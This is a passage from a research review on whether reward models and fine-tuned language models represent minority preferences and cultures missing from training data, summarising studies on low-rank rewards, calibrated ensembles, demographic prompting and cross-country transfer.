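The average error is only 3% of the average squared size of users' rewards. A developer who chose the rank based on average accuracy could easily stop at a rank of two.

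The features the model discards depend on their average squared weight, not just on how few users care about them, so a small group with very strong feelings can keep its feature. They also depend on how much each feature varies across the responses. If formality varied half as much as the other features, its contribution to the average would fall to a quarter. Real reward models learn from choices rather than numerical rewards, so the calculation is only an approximation for them.

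A model can avoid the loss without a higher rank by storing the population's average weights separately, as Eldagla and colleagues' model does. Everyone in this population gives advice a weight of 1, so two directions can then represent all the remaining differences.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the trained model can rank one response above another even if every annotator prefers the other. This can happen because the model has to fit all comparisons with the same weights, so more influential comparisons can override the unanimous one.

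### The same problem in recommender systems

Recommender systems also compress many people's tastes into a few dimensions. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) studied 1,867 listeners and 1,529 artists on the music site LastFM. The system needed an average of 78 dimensions to halve its error for the most popular tenth of artists, and 455 for the least popular tenth.

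Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) prove in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* that this kind of compression can cause a system to recommend popular items to minority users who don't like them. Suppose 90 users each give the same 10 popular items a rating of 1, while 10 other users each give the same 5 niche items a rating of 1. All other ratings are zero. Each group's ratings form one direction, whose strength is √(90 × 10) = 30 for the majority and √(10 × 5) ≈ 7 for the minority. If the system keeps only directions stronger than 10, it estimates every minority user's ratings as zero. All items then tie for these users, so the system recommends the most popular one, which is its rule for breaking ties.

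The theorem applies only when the two groups like entirely different items, every majority direction is stronger than every minority direction, and the system's cut-off falls between the two sets. Chatbot users share many preferences, so a minority would still benefit from accurate and fluent answers, just as the formality group still gets practical advice in the three-feature example.

Fedorova and colleagues also trained a small language model on data from the site Goodreads to recommend books. The data didn't fully meet the theorem's conditions, but the model still mostly recommended popular books to readers of niche ones.

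### New users start at the average

A model may represent a rare feature perfectly and still serve a newcomer badly, because it has no data on how much that person values the feature. In the three-feature population, the average weights are 1 for advice, 0.38 for spiritual content and 0.05 for formality. These are close to the majority's weights, so using them as the default suits most newcomers well. For someone who values formality, the model would predict a 51% chance of choosing the formal version of a reply when the true chance is 73%. Generic user vectors cause a similar problem when developers train them on pooled choices.

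If the system penalises departures from the average, the average still influences its estimate of a user after the first few choices. Suppose the penalty counts as much as ten of the user's answers, and each answer reveals the user's weight on spiritual content exactly. A newcomer who dislikes spiritual content, with a weight of −0.5, has to give eight answers before the estimate becomes negative, while the estimate for a newcomer who shares the majority's preference has the right sign from the start.

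In the tests by Eldagla and colleagues, this kind of penalty pulled new users' personal weights towards zero, so predictions stayed close to those of the shared direction. This did little harm in their data, where personal weights didn't improve accuracy anyway. A weaker penalty would let unusual users depart from the average sooner, but would also make everyone's estimates noisier.

### What each remedy needs to know

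| Remedy | What the developer needs | Can it help a group with no training users? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Labels for minority users or their choices | No |
| Group specialists distilled into one model | Group labels during training and enough choices from each group | No |
| Ensemble calibrated to disagreement | Several people's choices on the same pairs, without their identities | No |
| Higher rank | Choices linked to individual users | Only if training users together valued the features it needs |
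| Worst-case training over listed objectives | A way to score each objective | Yes, if its values are a mixture of the listed objectives |

Reweighting addresses the imbalance in the training signal by making minority choices count for more, but if the rank is too low, it can shift error to another group. Suppose each formality lover in the three-feature population is given 4.75 times the weight, raising the group's effective share to 20%. With a rank of two, this group's squared error falls from 0.51 to 0.02, but the error for people who dislike spiritual content rises from 0.15 to 0.58. Raising the rank to three would remove both errors.

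Balanced numbers may not be enough either. Samadi and colleagues compressed photographs of faces and found that the error was higher for women than for men, even when both were equally represented. For two labelled groups, their algorithm uses at most one more dimension than the best fair compression and does as well for the worse-off group. They measure each group's loss relative to the best compression for that group alone.

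PAFO is based on group specialists. Zhao and colleagues first train a model on everyone's choices, then continue training a copy on the minority's choices. On PersonalLLM, this specialist was 86.7% accurate for the minority but only 74.5% for the majority. The minority's choices therefore contained much more usable information than the first model had learned.

The next step, distillation, trains one model to reproduce the specialists' predictions. For each comparison, the model learns from both the user's choice and the prediction of the specialist for that user's group. The final model doesn't need group labels, but it keeps only about 29% of the specialist's advantage for the PersonalLLM minority.

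**Calibrated ensembles** don't need group labels at any stage. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models and gives each a share of the total weight. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the models that prefer A have a share of the weight equal to the share of people who prefer A. If 70% of people prefer A, models with 70% of the weight should prefer it too.

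The researchers prove that the number of models needed for a mean squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models often matched the split in people's choices better than any single model could. This comparison counts only which response each model ranks higher, so a single model gets no credit for predicting a 60–40 split.

A small calibration error doesn't guarantee that the ensemble represents a small minority. If 10% of people disagree with the rest on every pair, an ensemble that leaves them out has a squared error of only 0.01. The paper also proposes removing reward models that disagree too often with the population, to exclude extreme views. Depending on the threshold, this could remove the only model that represents the minority.

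You can't tell from an ensemble which people hold which views, because many different populations produce the same pairwise votes. A newcomer has to choose one of its models or see responses from several. If the system picks a model at random, each with probability equal to its weight, a member of the 10% minority gets one that suits them only 10% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest another approach that works without labels, which is to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. Developers can therefore use low values as a warning of hidden disagreement.

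A cautious system can use the same predictions to avoid responses that some people would score very low. With one version of the method, the reward model scored the harmful response higher on 13% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. This caution can protect a minority from responses it strongly dislikes, but it can also suppress responses that only the minority wants.

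### Groups with no training users

Reweighting, specialists and calibrated ensembles all start from the minority's own choices, so they have nothing to work with when a group is missing.

Developers can sometimes list values without first finding people who hold them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a language model that takes weights over several known objectives as input. The usual approach draws these weights at random during training, which can leave the model poorly trained for some combinations. This method instead searches for the distributions of weights on which the model does worst and trains on those. It could prepare a model for a group whose mix of values no training user shared.

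The objectives still have to include what the group wants. As with LoRe, whose weights can't be negative, they also have to include the opposite of any listed quality the group dislikes. A new user also has to state their weights or make enough choices for the system to estimate them.

Other people could also provide feedback on the group's behalf. In their Goodreads experiment, Fedorova and colleagues simulated a campaign in which 80% of mainstream readers added a niche book to their shelves and interacted with other books by niche authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with very little effect on the model's overall accuracy. Those readers were already in the data, but stand-ins could in principle also teach a reward model the preferences of a missing group. They would have to know what the group wants, and any mistakes they made would enter the training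 data.

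## Does alignment carry over to countries and groups missing from the data?

Developers often know something about people who gave no feedback, such as their age, education or country. The language model has also learned about many cultures from its original training text. Demographic labels add almost nothing to predictions about a new individual. Country names help more, and training a model on the customs of some countries improves its answers about the customs of others. But there is little direct evidence that what a model learns about people's values or preferences in some countries carries over to countries missing from the training data.

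### What a label adds for a new person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn how people's backgrounds affect their judgments. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people rated how offensive, polite, intimate, positive or safe a text was. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, with the same kind of output layer as a reward model, to predict each person's rating of a text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

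| Information added to the text | New texts, known people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Four demographic attributes | Small improvement | Negligible |
| ID number | Much larger improvement | Negligible |
| Both | About the same as the ID alone | Negligible |

An ID number can't help a model predict the judgments of someone who isn't in the training data. The attributes could have helped if the model had learned how age or education affects judgments. Instead, they mainly improved predictions for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the data, so the combination worked like an ID. If only one man in his sixties with a graduate degree rates the training texts, the model can learn to predict his ratings from those attributes. It will then predict similar ratings for other men with the same attributes.

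These new people came from the same studies as the training users. A label for a group with no training users should help even less, because the model has no examples of how people in that group judge texts.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a network designed around demographic groups. The network contains several subnetworks, and for each prediction a gate chooses two or three of them based on the text, the person's attributes and a vector for that individual. On the largest of five datasets, in which 17,172 people rated comments for toxicity, the network had the lowest error of all the methods tested in every demographic group. Its results on the other four were more mixed.

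This is consistent with the earlier result, because most of the people weren't new. On four of the datasets, between 85% and 92% of annotators appeared in both training and test data. The overlap was only 40% for toxicity, which makes that result more encouraging. But the scores combine known and new people. A clean test would score only the new people, with and without their attributes.

### Why a label can fit the group and miss the person

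People's judgments vary within groups as well as between them, and a group label captures only the variation between groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier in which attributes such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variance in most subjective tasks.

Suppose a label explains 10% of the variance, and people's scores have a standard deviation of 1. Predicting that everyone will match their group's average reduces the typical error only from 1 to √0.9, or about 0.95. If there are two groups of equal size, their averages are 0.63 apart, which a survey of a few hundred people would easily detect. But if you pick one person at random from each group, the person from the lower-scoring group will have the higher score about 32% of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

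An average can also describe nobody in the group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment about laws that control women's bodies. Four men and four women rated its offensiveness on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. Both groups have the same average rating. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was told to answer as a woman, it gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all". That answer matches the ratings of two of the women but is at the opposite end of the scale from a third woman's.

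### Whom does demographic prompting help?

Occhipinti and colleagues tested this kind of prompting on 23 open-weight models, using the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy ratings from Orlikowski and colleagues' collection. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five points on the rating scale with the ratings members of each group gave. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and it is lower when more of the model's probability would have to move, or move further along the scale, to match the group's ratings.

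With no label in the prompt, the models came closest to White annotators and to those with a college education. Models not yet tuned to follow instructions scored 0.089 lower for Black annotators than for White annotators. Closing that gap would mean moving more than a third of the probability by one point on the scale. The gap was 0.047 for instruction-tuned models. Scores for men and women were almost equal.

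Adding a label had little effect on the instruction-tuned models' average score, but it moved predictions towards the judgments of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The harm was greatest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes made it worse. Larger models showed the same asymmetry, but models without instruction tuning didn't.

Xu and colleagues suggest adding ratings from a prompted language model when few people from a group have supplied data. They found that the model's ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings overall. Occhipinti and colleagues' results suggest that such ratings may be least reliable for minority groups, which are often the groups with little data.

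### Testing new questions in the same countries

A country name is also a demographic label, but language models are trained on far more text about countries than about, say, people aged 40 to 44. To learn whether alignment carries over to a missing country, researchers have to leave that country out of training, but most studies leave out something else.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained a model on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested it on six others left out of training, using responses from 12 countries. Each prompt described a respondent in about 60 words, including age, gender, country, religion and position on the survey's two main value dimensions. The model had to predict the respondent's answer.

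Ziaei also compared versions of the same model from successive stages of its training. The last column below shows how much the predicted answers varied within a country, as a percentage of how much people's real answers varied.

| Model | Correct answers | Spread compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction tuning | 50.3% | 122% |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 59% |
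| After preference training as well | 49.7% | 64% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 60% |
| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 50% |

Instruction tuning halved the spread and raised accuracy by less than one point. Fine-tuning on the survey raised accuracy much more, even though the test questions were new. The fine-tuned model scored above the 52.6% that would come from always choosing each question's most common answer across all 12 countries, so it had learned something beyond the overall majority view. But it was still less accurate than choosing each country's most common answer, which would have scored 63.2%.

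A model that gives its single best guess for each person should vary less than real people do, because people who fit the same description still give different answers. Low spread is therefore not always a fault. If the descriptions explained a quarter of the variance, perfect best guesses would have half the human spread, and drawing answers at random from the model's probabilities should then restore the missing spread. When Ziaei drew answers this way, only 3.7% of them changed, and the spread rose from 50% to 51% of the human spread. The model therefore gave its most likely answer a probability of about 96% on average, although that answer was right only 58% of the time.

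The loss was also uneven across countries. The survey-tuned model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in human answers for Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% for Nigeria. Mixing in answers from a model without this training raised the overall figure to 62% on a separate test set, where Nigeria reached only 36%. Nigerians were in the training data throughout, so including a country doesn't guarantee that a model represents its range of opinion.

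### Testing new people in the same countries

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, left out people. They fine-tuned six models on 20 respondents from each of 14 countries and tested them on 80 others per country, using the same 31 questions. They measured two things on a scale from 0 to 100:

- **Alignment** is how close the model's answers are to those of the people it is imitating.
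- **Diversity** is how much the model's answers differ when it imitates people from different countries.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. But diversity, which started between 17.5 and 31.2, fell below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 for real respondents. Before fine-tuning, the models used two or three different options per question, and afterwards they used between 1.1 and 1.7, so they often gave the same answer for every country. For example, 54% of respondents said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" for every person they imitated.

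A model can therefore gain alignment by learning which answers are popular across countries. This would make the model better for a country missing from the data if its people share the popular view, and worse if they don't.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) identifies a related problem with measuring alignment by distance alone. The models it tested placed every country near the middle of almost all six value dimensions. A country whose people really are near the middle therefore scores well, even if the model has learned nothing specific about it. India ranked as the best-aligned country on this measure.

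Zhang, Xu and Zhang also trained a version without data from the United States and Australia, but they give no separate scores for Americans and Australians, so the results don't show whether alignment carries over to the missing countries. They report scores for the Nigerian group that the models served worst. With all 14 countries in training, alignment with this group rose in three models and fell in three. Without the two countries, it fell in all six, by 3% to 24%. The American and Australian data may have improved alignment with this group, but removing it also made the training set 15% smaller.

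### Testing with a different survey

A model trained on one survey of a country's values may learn only how to answer that survey. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *PLURAL* by training and testing on separate frameworks. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. Language models turned each respondent's answers into realistic requests, each with one response that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. The first release contains about 500,000 of these comparisons, from 100 respondents in each of 20 countries.

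They then trained separate models for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, each on data from that country alone. They tested the models against GLOBE, a study of over 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies that scores cultures on nine dimensions. Each model responded to 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give bonuses by merit or equally, and another language model scored its responses on the same dimensions. The average distance between a model's scores and its country's GLOBE scores was up to 27.7% smaller than for strong baselines.

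The questions, their format and the kind of people surveyed were all new, but the country was the same. This is good evidence that values learned from one set of topics apply to other topics in the same country, at least on average.

Agarwal and colleagues also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who judged the trained models' responses to be more typical of their country's values. The researchers chose the 36 prompts on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the differences may be smaller in everyday use. A response can also be typical of India without being what a particular Indian user wants.

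Still, the method could help with missing countries because surveys cover many places that preference datasets don't. A developer could apply the same procedure to every country in the Integrated Values Survey. The remaining risk is that the language models that write the comparisons may distort what respondents meant. Agarwal and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% of the time using the generated comparisons, so most of the differences between countries survived.

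In *ACE-Align*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the World Values Survey and tested it on a different survey for 11 of their 14 countries. For the other three, all in Africa, they used a held-out fifth of the World Values Survey data. Their method teaches the model how a group's answers shift when only one attribute changes, such as from rural to urban. It also teaches the most common answer in each group.

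When the prompt gave a country and one other attribute, alignment rose from 81.3 to 85.9 out of 100. Training on the most common answers alone lowered it to 80.3, so the shifts between groups mattered. The gap between richer and poorer countries on the World Values Survey shrank from 3.4 points to 1.1. These gains were also for countries the researchers had data on.

Improving a model for one group can leave another as the worst served. Czolgowski and Iyasele measured how badly three models matched 63 demographic groups in three countries. They then fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on the five groups it matched worst, who were elderly Americans. They report that this reduced bias by 16.8% and improved the match for all five groups. But the five worst-served groups were now elderly Chinese people, a change that a developer testing only Americans would have missed. The researchers interpret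 this as bias moving between groups.

### Leaving whole countries out

Experiments that leave out whole countries are hard to find, and the two clearest ones test knowledge of customs instead of people's preferences.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 scenarios from a reference work on social customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at an Indonesian birthday party hands the host a present, and the model must say what the host should do. The documented custom is to open it later. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 67 of the countries and held out the other eight, which were from different parts of the world. The table shows how often the models' written advice matched the custom when the prompt named the country.

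| Model | Countries in training | Countries left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% → 70.4% (+11.8) | 60.2% → 67.0% (+6.8) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% → 73.9% (+10.0) | 62.5% → 70.5% (+8.0) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 73.7% → 78.2% (+4.5) | 73.7% → 77.3% (+3.6) |

Between 58% and 80% of the improvement carried over to countries the models hadn't trained on, probably because these countries were missing only from the fine-tuning data. When the prompt named no country, the original models' advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. The models already contained information about many of the customs, and fine-tuning may have trained them to use it. Fine-tuning would help less with a culture that few people have written about.

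Some of the gain may also come from style, because another language model wrote the answers used for training. Researchers could check this by training a model on the same scenarios with the countries shuffled. Any improvement that remained would not come from knowing about a particular country.

A second test, relevant to new users who explain their own culture to a chatbot, stated a false custom in the prompt. The original models gave correct advice for countries left out of training 16% to 47% of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 4% to 18%. Adding training examples that corrected false claims raised it to 86% to 93%, as high as for the countries in training. The ability to correct false claims therefore transferred fully to the left-out countries, although knowledge of customs transferred only in part.

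Because of this habit, the retrained models gave correct advice 6 to 7 points less often than the originals when the prompt stated a true custom of a left-out country. Arif and colleagues warn that such a model can dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. That would be especially harmful for members of a missing group, whose own explanations may be the best information the model has.

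*Zhyper* (Abdalla, Frey and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to turn a written description of a culture into an adapter for the language model. The researchers trained on questions and answers from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman and r/askmexico, which covered 14 countries. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about cultures, including those of countries with no forum in the training data.

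| Method | Countries in training | Countries not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 53.9% |
| Original model, told to play a role | 64.3% | 63.9% |
| One adapter trained on all the forums | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Zhyper | 70.2% | 67.8% |

For the missing countries, Zhyper scored about 14 points higher than the original model, but 10 of those points could be gained with a role-play instruction and no training. Training on other countries added another one to four points. Studies of missing countries therefore need a prompting baseline to separate what the model learned in training from what it already knew.

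Abdalla and colleagues also left out two whole regions, North America and Oceania, but English-language training text covers both well. Zhyper beat role-play in North America and did slightly worse in Oceania, where the reported percentages imply a test of only 26 questions.

Neither experiment aligns a model with feedback from people in some countries and then tests it on the preferences of people in another. In the closest test, the shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues found in PRISM did not help on Community Alignment, but the prompts and responses also differed between the two datasets.

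Researchers could run a better test with Community Alignment alone. They could leave out every Indian participant, train a reward model on the rest, and compare it with one trained on an equal amount of data that includes Indians. They could then collect a few comparisons from each of the remaining Indian participants to test whether few-shot adaptation closes the gap. If it does, the shared features already cover what those users want, and only the weights on those features needed to change.

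### Does transfer follow culture or language?

If training transfers best between related cultures, a developer could cover a missing country by recruiting people from a similar one. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) offers some support for this approach. Giving models a small set of examples from one Arab country improved their answers about everyday life in other Arab countries by 2% to 5% on average. Data from Jordan raised one model's multiple-choice accuracy by 34 points, but a gain that large from so few examples probably comes at least partly from the model learning how to answer the questions.

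By contrast, *MET* (2026) found that transfer followed similarity between languages, not between cultures. It tested moral reasoning in six languages by training a small model on one language at a time. Training on either Korean or Hindi, which share the same basic word order, raised F1, a measure of accuracy, by 2.1 points in the other. For Korean, that was about a fifth of the 9.8-point gain from training on Korean itself.

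*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection across languages, suggests that culture does matter. It finds that a shared cultural context may strengthen transfer, while expressions specific to one culture can weaken it. This finding and the one on moral dilemmas may both be right, since recognising an insult depends more on local references than reasoning through a moral dilemma does.

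Alignment carries over to a new language more easily when the culture stays the same. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* adapted models to the values of several cultures using English data, then tested them on survey questions translated into those cultures' languages. The 2025 paper reports consistent improvements across six models, including one that had not improved in English. A developer may not need feedback in every language a group speaks, but this result doesn't show that the group can be missing from the data.

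### How reliable are cultural evaluations?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether surveys measure a model's cultural alignment at all. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the full answer, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

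The results of indirect tests were also unstable. The researchers had models choose between cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six value dimensions.

In one experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model showed preferences when it had to choose between countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. This shows how much a conclusion can depend on a single answer option. It doesn't prove that the model has no bias, because a neutral answer could also hide a weak preference.

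The answer format affects results even in the more practical tests. In Arif and colleagues' scenarios, when the country was named, Gemma picked the option that fitted the local custom 84% of the time, but the advice it wrote itself fitted the custom only 63% of the time. Multiple-choice results such as Zhyper's may therefore overstate how well a model would advise someone from a country missing from the data.

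Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.1 times the gap between different countries' answers, or 1.9 times with an optimised prompt. By this measure, people in another country are a better guide to a country missing from the data than a language model imitating it. Part of the gap may arise because a model picks one option, while a country's average can fall between options.

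Last, they tested whether agreement on some issues predicts agreement on others. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the dimensions. With one or two dimensions, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance, both for real survey data and for models' imitations of it. The match improved as they added dimensions, partly because the two groupings then shared most of their data. The results for models are harder to interpret because each of the five models answered for a different set of 13 countries.

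Khan and colleagues say their results don't make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid, and that alignment may be stable or predictable in specific circumstances. Agarwal and colleagues may have found one such case. They trained models on answers to 41 groups of questions about values, and the benefit extended to a framework with different questions and respondents. Broad data about a country can therefore support predictions on new issues, but one or two value dimensions are a poor basis for them.
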